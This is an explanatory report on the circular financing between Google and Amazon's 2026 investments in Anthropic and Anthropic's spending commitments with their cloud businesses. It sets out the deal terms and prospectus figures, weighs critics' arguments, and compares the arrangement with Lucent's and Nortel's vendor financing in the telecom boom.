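# Circular financing in Google's investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's spending on Google Cloud

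## The April 2026 deals and why they were called circular

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. In April 2026 Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, announced within days of each other that they would invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic rents much of the computing power for Claude from the same two companies, so part of their investment can come back to them as payment for chips and servers. Commentators disagree about how much comes back and whether this is a problem.

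### The companies and their earlier ties

Dario Amodei and a group of former OpenAI colleagues launched Anthropic in 2021 (Quartz, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic sells access to Claude. Companies pay to build it into their own software, programmers pay for a coding agent called Claude Code, and consumers buy subscriptions. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

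All of this requires compute, meaning the chips, servers and power used to train and run AI models. Anthropic mostly buys compute as a service or leases it.

Google Cloud, one of the sellers, is the part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that rents out computers in its data centres. Its revenue rose 63 percent to $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Capital Brief, and 82 percent in the second, according to Alphabet's chief executive (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). It rents out Google's own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), which Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. Amazon's equivalent business is Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its AI chip is called Trainium.

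Google and Amazon also resell Claude to their cloud customers, through Vertex AI and Bedrock respectively, and both develop AI models that compete with it. A single company can therefore be Anthropic's cloud provider, shareholder, reseller and competitor, which is a good part of why outsiders find the accounts hard to read.

Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023, with $300 million. It added $2 billion later that year, according to CNBC figures relayed by Claw Times. By April 2026 Google had invested more than $3 billion and held about 14 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*. The contract capped Google's stake at about 15 percent and gave it no votes or board seat. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic over the same period.

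### What the companies announced in April

The first announcement, on 6 April, covered chips but no investment. Anthropic (2026) reported an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The agreement expanded an October 2025 deal for up to one million TPUs, which Anthropic had valued at "tens of billions of dollars". Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator dated the same day, states that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of the new capacity through Broadcom. It adds that how much of this capacity Anthropic uses depends on its "continued commercial success", a condition missing from Anthropic's press release.

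Amazon's deal came next, on 20 April. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon's statement described the cloud contract first and then introduced the investment with the word "Separately", but it made the later $20 billion conditional on "certain commercial milestones". *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found in the prospectus six months later that these milestones concern the delivery of computing capacity, so the later investment was tied to the cloud contract.

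Google's deal followed on Friday 24 April. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that day that Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Neither company published the targets at the time. Google Cloud would also supply 5 gigawatts of capacity over five years, with several more gigawatts possible after that, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* (2026). Press accounts differ on how this fits with the agreement of 6 April. The Next Web counted the 5 gigawatts on top of the earlier 3.5, whereas Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* described the new deal as an expansion of the old one, so adding the two figures may count some capacity twice.

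The headline figures were $40 billion for Google's investment in Anthropic and $25 billion for Amazon's. The two companies were investing only $15 billion of that $65 billion without further conditions.

In February Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the investment and $380 billion after it. Google and Amazon paid the February price, although by the time their deals were announced other investors were offering to buy in at more than $800 billion. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) concluded that Amazon had negotiated better terms than those investors could get. The Next Web attributed the lower price to Anthropic's preference for investors who bring compute as well as capital, which is plausible because chips were scarce and Anthropic had ready access to cash. Timing may partly explain Google's price, since the prospectus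 dates Google's share purchase agreement to March, only weeks after the February round.

### Gigawatts, run-rate revenue and backlog

Coverage of the deals leans on three measures that a newcomer can easily misread.

Gigawatts measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Google Cloud Deal Includes 1 Million TPUs* cites industry estimates, gathered by CNBC, that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion to build, including about $35 billion for chips. On that estimate, 5 gigawatts would cost about $250 billion to build. The amount a tenant pays differs from the building cost because it depends on the hardware, the length of the contract and how soon the capacity arrives.

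Google and Anthropic gave no dollar figure for their 5-gigawatt deal in April. In May, The Information reported that it was worth about $200 billion over five years, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Amazon's contract with Anthropic offers up to 5 gigawatts for more than $100 billion over ten years. Anthropic's amended prospectus later listed a minimum commitment to Google of about $121.3 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), but that figure and The Information's may not cover the same agreements.

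Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic put its own above $30 billion in April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A single month of $2.5 billion is enough to produce the April figure, and the company had not earned close to $30 billion in any twelve months. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter growth at 45 percent over the previous three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and leaves roughly $4.7 billion for the first. Four quarters like the first would make about $19 billion, so with sales rising this fast, the run rate depends heavily on which period is scaled up.

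Backlog is the value of signed customer contracts that a supplier has not yet delivered or counted as revenue. Investors watch it as a sign of future demand. Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to more than $460 billion, while AWS's was $364 billion. The Information estimated that Anthropic's reported $200 billion equaled more than 40 percent of Google's total. If that is right, a very large part of Google Cloud's backlog comes from one young company in which Google owns shares.

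### Where the word "circular" comes from

Sellers have long lent money to their customers or invested in them, a practice called vendor financing. *Circular Financing Is Quietly Fueling the AI Boom* (Becher, 2025) gives the best-known example, the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers money to buy more equipment. Circular financing is the name for the AI version, in which the supplier usually takes shares in the customer instead of making a loan, and the customer signs a long contract for the supplier's chips or cloud services. Becher notes that the arrangement is legal. The term refers only to how the money moves, so a customer in a circular deal may or may not have a real use for what it buys.

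Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon were called circular well before 2026. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. By the FTC's count, these had already involved more than $20 billion of investment. The partnerships required the developers to spend a large portion of their partner's investment on that partner's cloud, which the news report *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* called "circular spending".

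The label "circular" was already in use when the April deals were announced. On the day of Google's announcement, Axios wrote that "The AI financing circle keeps circling" and listed the two investments alongside the gigawatts of computing capacity in each deal. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon had made a similar arrangement with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion and striking a $100 billion cloud deal.

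### One dollar, there and back

When Google sends Anthropic one dollar of its $10 billion, it receives a dollar's worth of non-voting preferred shares. Neither company has earned anything yet, because money a company raises by selling shares is not revenue.

A dollar that Google invests in Anthropic is mixed with money from customers and other investors, so no one can trace which bill it is used for. It may go unspent for some time, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. If Anthropic does spend it, the most likely use is compute, which by Zinner's account cost the company about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue. Some of that went to Google Cloud, and some to Amazon and other suppliers.

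If Anthropic spends the dollar on Google Cloud, it gets a dollar's worth of time on Google's chips. Google Cloud records a dollar of revenue as it delivers the service. Google then has its dollar back and still owns the shares.

When Anthropic spends Google's investment on Google Cloud, Google keeps as profit only what remains after paying for the chips, the building and the electricity. Anthropic has given up a share of its ownership in exchange for the money, and it has used the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' requests. If customers pay more for the answers than the chips cost, Anthropic can pay its next bill with that outside money, but if they pay less, it needs another investor.

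The same dollar can also show up outside cloud revenue. Google counts the contract in its backlog from signing, years before it delivers most of the service. If a later investor pays a higher price for Anthropic's shares, Google can also report the rise in the value of its own holding as profit without selling anything, which is called an unrealised gain.

The route this money takes is much clearer than the amount that follows it. Google's first $10 billion would cover 5% of the reported $200 billion cloud contract, and the full $40 billion would cover 20%. Amazon's $25 billion would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to AWS. If the rest comes from customers who pay for Claude because they find it useful, the circular funding is a small part of a larger and fairly ordinary business. But investors pay early, while cloud bills arrive over many years, so the suppliers' share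 of the funding could be much higher at the start than over the life of the contracts.

The first question is therefore who pays for the compute. Answering it requires figures for cash received and cash spent, which the April press releases did not give. The second is how much of Alphabet's and Amazon's reported growth and profit depends on a company they partly own, and whether an outsider could tell from their accounts. The third is who loses if Claude's sales disappoint. Anthropic would still owe large payments, but its suppliers would also have built data centres for a customer that could not fill them, and their shares in that customer would be worth less. A buyer would need to consider all three questions when deciding what to pay for shares in any of these companies.

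## What Google and Amazon promised Anthropic, and what it owes them

The April announcements gave totals but left out most of the terms, many of which Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. It amended the prospectus on 2, 10 and 17 November and filed the final version on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. The filings support the announced size of both investments, though arriving at Google's $40 billion takes some calculation. They do not contain the $200 billion that Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend with Google.

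Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the prospectus, mostly copies of contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google among them. The list includes neither cloud contract, so outsiders know what Anthropic owes Google and Amazon for computing only from Anthropic's summary in the prospectus. Anthropic also blacked out parts of the agreements it published, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the units of capacity behind Amazon's, and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. US securities rules allow this for details that a company treats as confidential and not material, which roughly means too minor to change an investor's decision.

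### How Google's money adds up to $40 billion

Zinner found in the prospectus that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting Series G-2 preferred shares under a March share purchase agreement. This is the $10 billion in cash reported in April. The agreement also allows Anthropic to request up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Anthropic had drawn none of that by 30 June.

Those two amounts make $30 billion. The same agreement also let Google buy up to $10 billion of shares at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, but this option does not supply the other $10 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explained that any purchase would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. Google would be paying money it had already promised, but earlier and in a different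 form.

The missing $10 billion probably reached Anthropic in May. Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion Series H funding round that month, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. Roughly $15 billion of the round came from cloud companies that had already committed it, according to Fortune (2026), and $5 billion of that was Amazon's. The remaining $10 billion may not all have been Google's, because Microsoft had also promised Anthropic up to $5 billion in November 2025.

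Two other figures point to Google, however. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Google's total investment before the IPO at about $23 billion. Of that, Google had invested a little over $3 billion by the April announcement and paid $10 billion for the G-2 shares, which leaves about $10 billion for a later purchase. Rijo also reports that Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, the same amount that Bloomberg described in April as conditional. If Anthropic had already received $10 billion of it in Series H, $20 billion would remain, which is the amount Anthropic listed as available. Alphabet's filings also list a $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed "private company", which Cape Fear Advisors matched to Anthropic.

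The $40 billion most likely consists of $10 billion for the G-2 shares, $10 billion in Series H and the $20 billion that Anthropic could request.

Google then used its option. Anthropic had recorded no purchase in its filing of 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that by the following week Anthropic had named seven companies that would buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale if the IPO went ahead. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the private sale had closed at $83 a share, with Google among the buyers. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and the amount that Anthropic could still request fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

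By that date, Google had paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion. Its latest $10 billion payment gave Anthropic new cash but fulfilled an existing promise. The chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion purchase in the same private sale also counted against an earlier commitment, so suppliers had already pledged nearly half of the $26 billion.

Google paid the same price as the public for these shares, so the option gave it no discount. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the $350 billion valuation at which Google had bought its G-2 shares. Any bargain Google got from the April deal therefore came from that first purchase.

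### When Google can hold money back

To receive the remaining $10 billion, Anthropic must meet conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties, and its revenue over the previous twelve months must reach set targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets. Google can defer the funding linked to them.

Under the revenue condition, Google may wait to invest if Anthropic's sales fall short, which is when Anthropic is most likely to need outside cash. The twelve-month measure softens this a little, because Anthropic's sales have been growing so fast that its twelve-month total would keep rising for some time after monthly sales levelled off. How much this helps depends on the size of the targets, which Anthropic blacked out. The IPO purchase removed the problem for $10 billion of the money, because Anthropic already has that cash.

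Google received Class N shares in the private sale. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. They generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Google can sell to investors who want a vote. Zinner points out that the financing contracts give suppliers other rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw money, but adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

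The agreements also limit Google's ownership to 14.99 percent, although Google can waive the limit. Google held 13.4 percent of the outstanding shares after the IPO and the private sale. If it invested the remaining $10 billion at the IPO price, its stake would rise to roughly 14 percent, still below the limit. If an investment would put Google over the limit, the excess would become an interest-free loan to Anthropic instead of shares.

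### What Anthropic owes Google

Anthropic must buy at least $121.3 billion of services from Google from April 2026 to July 2033, even if it needs less capacity, according to Lichtenberg's report on the final prospectus. The figure was about $114.5 billion in the October prospectus, and Anthropic raised it by $6.8 billion in an amendment one week later, on 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the contract as a hosting agreement that the companies signed in March and amended through October, so a late change to the contract may explain the increase.

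This is a minimum commitment, and Anthropic must pay Google for any shortfall through a true-up payment, subject to some adjustments and exceptions in the prospectus. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion for capacity it had not used. The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract, but the payments don't have to be even and could well start lower and rise as Google delivers more chips.

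Anthropic can leave the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so it cannot cancel because demand for Claude is weak. Its contracts with other suppliers are more flexible. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, are worth up to $120.5 billion, almost the same as the Google minimum, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic can also cancel parts of its Microsoft contract if Microsoft has not delivered the capacity.

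No account of the Google contract mentions a similar right to cancel undelivered capacity. Sean argues that the cloud companies will collect their minimums only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity, though among the three large cloud contracts he found this written out only in Microsoft's. Cloud contracts normally work this way, and it would be strange for Anthropic to pay for chips that Google had failed to install. Late delivery by Google might reduce the minimum under the adjustments and exceptions, or it might count as a breach. It is unclear from the public summary which would apply.

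In addition to the $121.3 billion, Anthropic has arranged to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The cost depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, prices, and whether the parties meet certain conditions. Google is only one of the providers, so it would receive only part of the money.

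Forlini's (2026) account of the prospectus, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added this estimate to $417 billion of other commitments and described the total as money that Anthropic had committed to spend. Anthropic left the estimate out of its table of contractual obligations. Leaving it out is safer when measuring what Anthropic must pay, because Anthropic has agreed to buy the capacity but the amount is still uncertain. However, omitting it entirely would understate how much business Google can expect from Anthropic.

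### The $200 billion that does not appear in the filings

Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) attributes The Information's May report of $200 billion over five years to one person with knowledge of the agreement. The prospectus gives a smaller amount over a longer period. The gap is wider than the totals suggest, because the reported figure averages $40 billion a year, well over twice the average of $16.5 billion a year under the minimum.

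The $200 billion may have been what Anthropic expected to spend, and the $121.3 billion what it must spend. A customer that plans to grow quickly would want a minimum well below its forecast. But The Information called the $200 billion a commitment and compared it with Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts. If its source was describing a forecast, the comparison was misleading.

The two figures may instead cover different contracts. The agreement Anthropic announced on 6 April was with both Google and Broadcom, and part of the capacity was to come through Broadcom. The October prospectus showed $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) counted these leases separately from the Google minimum. Someone describing the arrangement in May could easily have attributed part of the Broadcom money to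 Google.

The TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 could also fill the gap. Adding all of it to the minimum gives $246 billion to $271 billion, which is more than $200 billion, but Google might supply only part of it. About $79 billion would bring the total to $200 billion. No source gives Google's share of the later capacity, so that figure is only the amount needed to fill the gap, and this explanation doesn't account for the five-year term. A third possibility is that the contract changed between May and October, when the companies were still amending it.

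Zinner declined to treat the prospectus as a correction of the earlier report, because Anthropic does not establish that both figures cover the same agreements. That conclusion is right, since the two figures cannot be reconciled with any confidence from the public record. The $121.3 billion figure is more useful because Anthropic gave it, along with dates and terms, in a document for which it is legally responsible, while the $200 billion figure comes from one anonymous source.

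The arrangement looks more circular when measured against the minimum than against a $200 billion contract, because Google's full $40 billion would cover 33 percent of the minimum, compared with 20 percent of the larger figure. Using the minimum also makes Google appear less dependent on Anthropic, since it would have been about 26 percent of Google Cloud's backlog at the end of March, instead of more than 40 percent.

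### Amazon's terms

Amazon's April announcement matches the prospectus more closely. Amazon announced a commitment of "more than $100 billion", and the contract sets a minimum of $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. The main terms resemble Google's. Anthropic must pay any shortfall, and it can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. The minimum averages about $11.0 billion a year, two-thirds of the Google figure.

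Amazon's $25 billion is also easier to trace. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of G-2 preferred shares under its April agreement and another $5 billion of shares in Series H. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) found both purchases in Amazon's second-quarter report, which also shows that the Series H purchase used $5 billion of a $20 billion financing facility. Amazon took no part in the November private sale, so it has paid $10 billion of the $25 billion, compared with Google's $30 billion of $40 billion.

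| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Investment announced in April | Up to $40 billion | Up to $25 billion |
| Paid by 20 November | About $30 billion | About $10 billion |
| Still available to Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| Main condition on the rest | Anthropic's revenue, and terms in other compute agreements | Computing capacity |
| Ownership cap | 14.99 percent | 12 percent |
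| Minimum Anthropic must spend | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Average minimum per year | About $16.5 billion | About $11.0 billion |

Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. The money should therefore arrive at about the time Anthropic needs to pay for more computing. Because Google's condition is based on revenue, a fall in Claude's sales could delay Google's money without delaying Amazon's, while slow construction at Amazon's data centres could delay only Amazon's.

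Amazon's ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12 percent, yet it held 14.6 percent of the outstanding shares after the IPO, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive the cap. The two percentages probably use different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of about 13.3 billion shares, but would be 12 percent of about 16.2 billion, a total that might include loans not yet converted into shares and shares promised to employees.

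Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Some of the notes did not convert because the new shares would have taken Amazon past the cap. In October, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of these notes, which pay no interest. More of them became shares at the IPO. If all the rest converted, Amazon would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent of Anthropic. Because of the cap, Amazon's next $5 billion might also be partly or wholly an interest-free loan.

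When the older loans fall due, Amazon may take the principal in cash or choose a "set-off", an unusual form of repayment that cancels Anthropic's debt against money Amazon owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. That money probably includes payments for Claude. If Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on a loan and Amazon owed Anthropic $1 billion under one of those agreements, Amazon could keep its payment and treat the loan as repaid. This would protect Amazon if Anthropic were short of cash, because Amazon would not have to wait with other lenders for its money.

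The set-off applies to what Amazon owes Anthropic, so it does not reduce the $110.0 billion that Anthropic must spend on AWS. Amazon also has little reason to use it while Anthropic's share price is anywhere near its present level. The notes outstanding before the IPO could convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that these would be worth about $152.8 billion at $83 each. Repayment would have brought Amazon $6.2 billion, which would exceed the value of the shares only if their price fell below about $3.40.

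### Whether Anthropic must spend the investment with the investor

Anthropic's earlier partnerships with Google and Amazon did carry such a requirement, according to the FTC's 2025 study. Detailed accounts of the 2026 financing agreements mention no such clause. Anthropic intends to use the money from the IPO and the private sale, including Google's $10 billion, for general corporate purposes. These include compute, but Anthropic did not promise to buy compute from any particular supplier.

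Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but their agreement explicitly limits the loan to covering rent on equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, and Broadcom will never pay it out in cash. Rijo found that restriction unredacted in the exhibits. The redactions are unlikely to cover a similar restriction on Google's or Amazon's money, because Anthropic would struggle to argue that a restriction on billions of dollars was too minor to disclose.

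The cloud contracts make such a clause largely unnecessary. Anthropic must spend at least $231.3 billion with Google and Amazon, several times what the two companies pledged to invest in April, so each can expect its money back in cloud payments without tracking how Anthropic spends the investment. Anthropic would owe both minimums in full even if it never requested the $25 billion of investment that remains available.

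## The case that the money goes in a circle

Critics of these deals object that a supplier can make its sales and profits look better than they are by funding its customers. Their objection does not depend on a clause that forces Anthropic to spend Google's money at Google.

The complaint about circular financing started with other companies. Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned circular deals. In one much-criticised deal, Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Earlier that year, The Information had written that Anthropic spent at least part of Amazon's and Google's money on their cloud services.

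On the morning of 24 April 2026, hours before Google's investment became public, Bloomberg's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) reported that such deals were adding to investors' worry about a bubble. Axios made its remark about the AI financing circle later that day but did not argue that the circle did harm. Arguments that it did came after 29 April, when Alphabet and Amazon reported large first-quarter profits, much of which came from their Anthropic shares.

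Critics who wrote over the next few weeks tended to combine four claims. They said that Google and Amazon were buying their own revenue, that their investment attracted other people's money, that they reported the rising value of their Anthropic shares as profit, and that they used the resulting growth to justify building more data centres. Each claim depends on different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

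### Buying their own revenue

Hera Hyeonseo Lee, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, described the circle in four steps: invest, spend, book and justify. In Lee's account, Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on AWS, and Amazon books that spending as revenue. The growing revenue supports Amazon's share price, which justifies the next investment.

Lee reports that Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on AWS in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The total, about $4 billion, is half of the $8 billion that Amazon invested between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic also had customers and other investors in that period, so the figures do not show whose money it spent. But Amazon's investment was large enough to cover the whole bill, so the critics' suspicion is reasonable for those years.

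Some critics go further and describe the investment as cloud credits, which Anthropic could spend only with Google. Alberto wrote in May, in *How the AI Industry Runs on Its Own Money*, that $30 billion of Google's $40 billion was compute credits. However, Bloomberg reported the $30 billion as further investment, and the prospectus describes share purchases, not credits.

Alberto's own totals also show that the investments could cover only part of Anthropic's promised cloud spending. He counted $330 billion that Anthropic had promised to spend with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, against $88 billion of investment from those three and Nvidia. Even if all $88 billion came back as cloud revenue, Anthropic would have to find almost three-quarters of the $330 billion elsewhere.

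### A vote of confidence

The economist Dean Baker (2026) answers that arithmetic by separating direct funding from indirect funding in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amazon and Alphabet fund Anthropic directly when they buy its shares. They also fund it indirectly, because investment from two huge, well-established companies gives other investors more confidence to invest. Baker concludes that a substantial portion of what Anthropic spends on computing from the two companies comes from them, directly or indirectly.

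Baker's figures for direct funding in 2026 are too low. He counts $5 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Alphabet, but the filings and later accounts point to about $10 billion and $30 billion. The larger amounts support his argument less than they might seem to, because Google's latest $10 billion reached Anthropic only around the day he published, and Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised.

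The indirect part is harder to assess. It is most convincing for 2023, when Anthropic was small and having Google as a shareholder must have reassured people. By April 2026, outsiders were offering to pay more than twice the price that Google and Amazon paid. Baker could count the roughly $50 billion that other investors supplied in the May funding round as indirect funding, but by that reasoning he could count money from anyone who knew that Google was a shareholder. It is hard to think of evidence that would prove him wrong.

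Google and Amazon resell Claude and supply the chips it runs on, so they know more than most investors about how much customers use it. Other investors may therefore learn something true about Anthropic's business from the two companies' decisions to invest.

Lee makes the narrower claim that outside investors do their own research and set their own price, but that Anthropic's access to Google's and Amazon's computing affects what they find. I think this is the better claim to defend.

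Anthropic would surely be worth less without those contracts. The same is true of any company that secures a scarce supply, but most such companies do not get that supply from their own shareholders.

### Reporting the rise in value as profit

Since 2018, US accounting rules have required companies' reported profit to include unrealised gains and losses on most shares they own. Roytburg (2026) found in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes* that such gains, mainly on Anthropic, made up nearly half of Alphabet's first-quarter profit.

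Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Roytburg that the accounting was uncontroversial. He was more concerned about who sets the price of Anthropic's shares. Huge numbers of buyers and sellers set the price of Apple's shares, but before Anthropic went public, its value depended on what a small group of investors had agreed to pay in the latest funding round. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic and do business with it, so they can "control or influence the value of one of their own assets".

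Lee calls this a second circuit, alongside the one that produces cloud revenue. She contrasts Amazon with Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company. Berkshire's profits also swing with the price of its shares in Apple and Coca-Cola, but it does not sell cloud services to Apple.

Roytburg concludes that the more Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, the more profit they can report. The April deals are a poor example of this because both companies bought at February's price, which gave them no reason to mark up the shares they already owned. Amazon told Roytburg that its first-quarter gain came from the February funding round and from converting some of its notes into shares. Amazon also said that its investment was separate from its commercial relationship with Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with a contract under which Amazon invests its next $15 billion as Anthropic reaches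 capacity milestones.

Lee says that "The circularity is partial, but it is real", which seems right for the gains of early 2026. Willens's objection has been much weaker since 19 November, because the public market now sets Anthropic's share price.

### Growth as a reason to build

Finally, Alberto argues that a growing backlog makes shareholders comfortable with Alphabet's plan to spend $190 billion on construction and equipment in 2026. He notes that Google's shares rose about 2 percent in after-hours trading when The Information reported Anthropic's $200 billion commitment. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of the more than $2 trillion backlog at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. Part of the demand that justifies the construction therefore comes from companies that these cloud providers fund.

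IEEE ComSoc's *Merry-go-round of dog chasing his tail* (2026), a blog post from an engineers' society, makes the same argument in angrier language. It contends that the cloud companies' investments allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to sign such large contracts. Its figures are inconsistent, however. It puts Google Cloud's backlog at $240 billion, little more than half the reported total, and then describes Anthropic's $200 billion as "nearly half" of the backlog, though it would be more than 80% of $240 billion.

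This is the most serious of the four claims because it involves physical construction. Investors who discover that a profit was only on paper can pay less for the shares the next day, but Google cannot reverse the construction of a data centre. Paper profits also don't provide the cash to build one. Lee points out that Amazon reported $30.3 billion of profit in a quarter when its free cash flow over the previous twelve months (the cash left after running costs and construction) had fallen 95 percent to $1.2 billion.

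Lee also argues that the effect reaches household savings. Higher reported profits can raise Amazon's share price and therefore its weight in stock-market indexes, so retirement funds that track those indexes hold more of it. She accepts that index funds do this with any overvalued share. By August, DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) was warning of a domino effect if the bubble burst.

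The weak point of this argument is the size of Anthropic's role. Its minimum commitment to Google was about a quarter of Google Cloud's backlog in March, which is a lot for one customer, but the other three-quarters came from other customers. A cloud company can also build too much for a customer in which it owns no shares, so the risk of overbuilding does not depend on circular financing.

### What Lucent and Nortel lent

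Critics usually support their case by pointing to vendor financing during the telecom boom. In a typical account from October 2025, the investor Tomasz Tunguz said that Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent billions to telephone companies, many of which then went bankrupt. Lucent's and Nortel's filings support the outline of this account but suggest that its lesson is less simple.

Lucent made network equipment and had once been part of AT&T. Many of its customers were new telephone companies that wanted to build networks before they had the subscribers to pay for them. To win the work, Lucent had to offer them long-term loans or guarantee loans from other lenders. Lucent got a sale, but repayment depended on whether the new network attracted enough subscribers.

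Treasury & Risk (2002), drawing on the recollections of Martina Hund-Mejean, a Lucent finance executive, reports that Lucent's sales staff ignored warnings that customers might not be able to pay. If a customer lacked the money, the staff offered enough Lucent-backed financing to close the deal and keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates that Wall Street liked.

Lucent's promises to customers peaked at $8.1 billion in September 2000, according to Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). That was 28 percent of its revenue for the year. Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001 gives a total of $5.2 billion at the end of 2000, above the $3.1 billion in Tunguz's account. The table shows what happened next. Nortel's published totals leave out money it had set aside for losses, so the table adds that back to make the two companies' totals comparable.

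| | Total promised | Already borrowed or guaranteed | Set aside for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2001 | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Lucent, September 2002 | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Nortel, December 2000 | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Nortel, December 2001 | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

Lucent took charges of about $1.8 billion on customer financing in its 2001 financial year and $765 million in 2002. Nortel more than doubled its provisions in a year. One of its borrowers, NETtel, received $150 million of credit before filing for bankruptcy. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

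Both manufacturers had expected to pass many of these loans on to banks and other investors. Nortel did so regularly in 1999 and 2000, but in 2001 outside lenders lost interest, partly because the credit ratings of Nortel and its customers had fallen. Lucent set up a trust in September 2000 to buy its customer loans. Two years later the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all in default.

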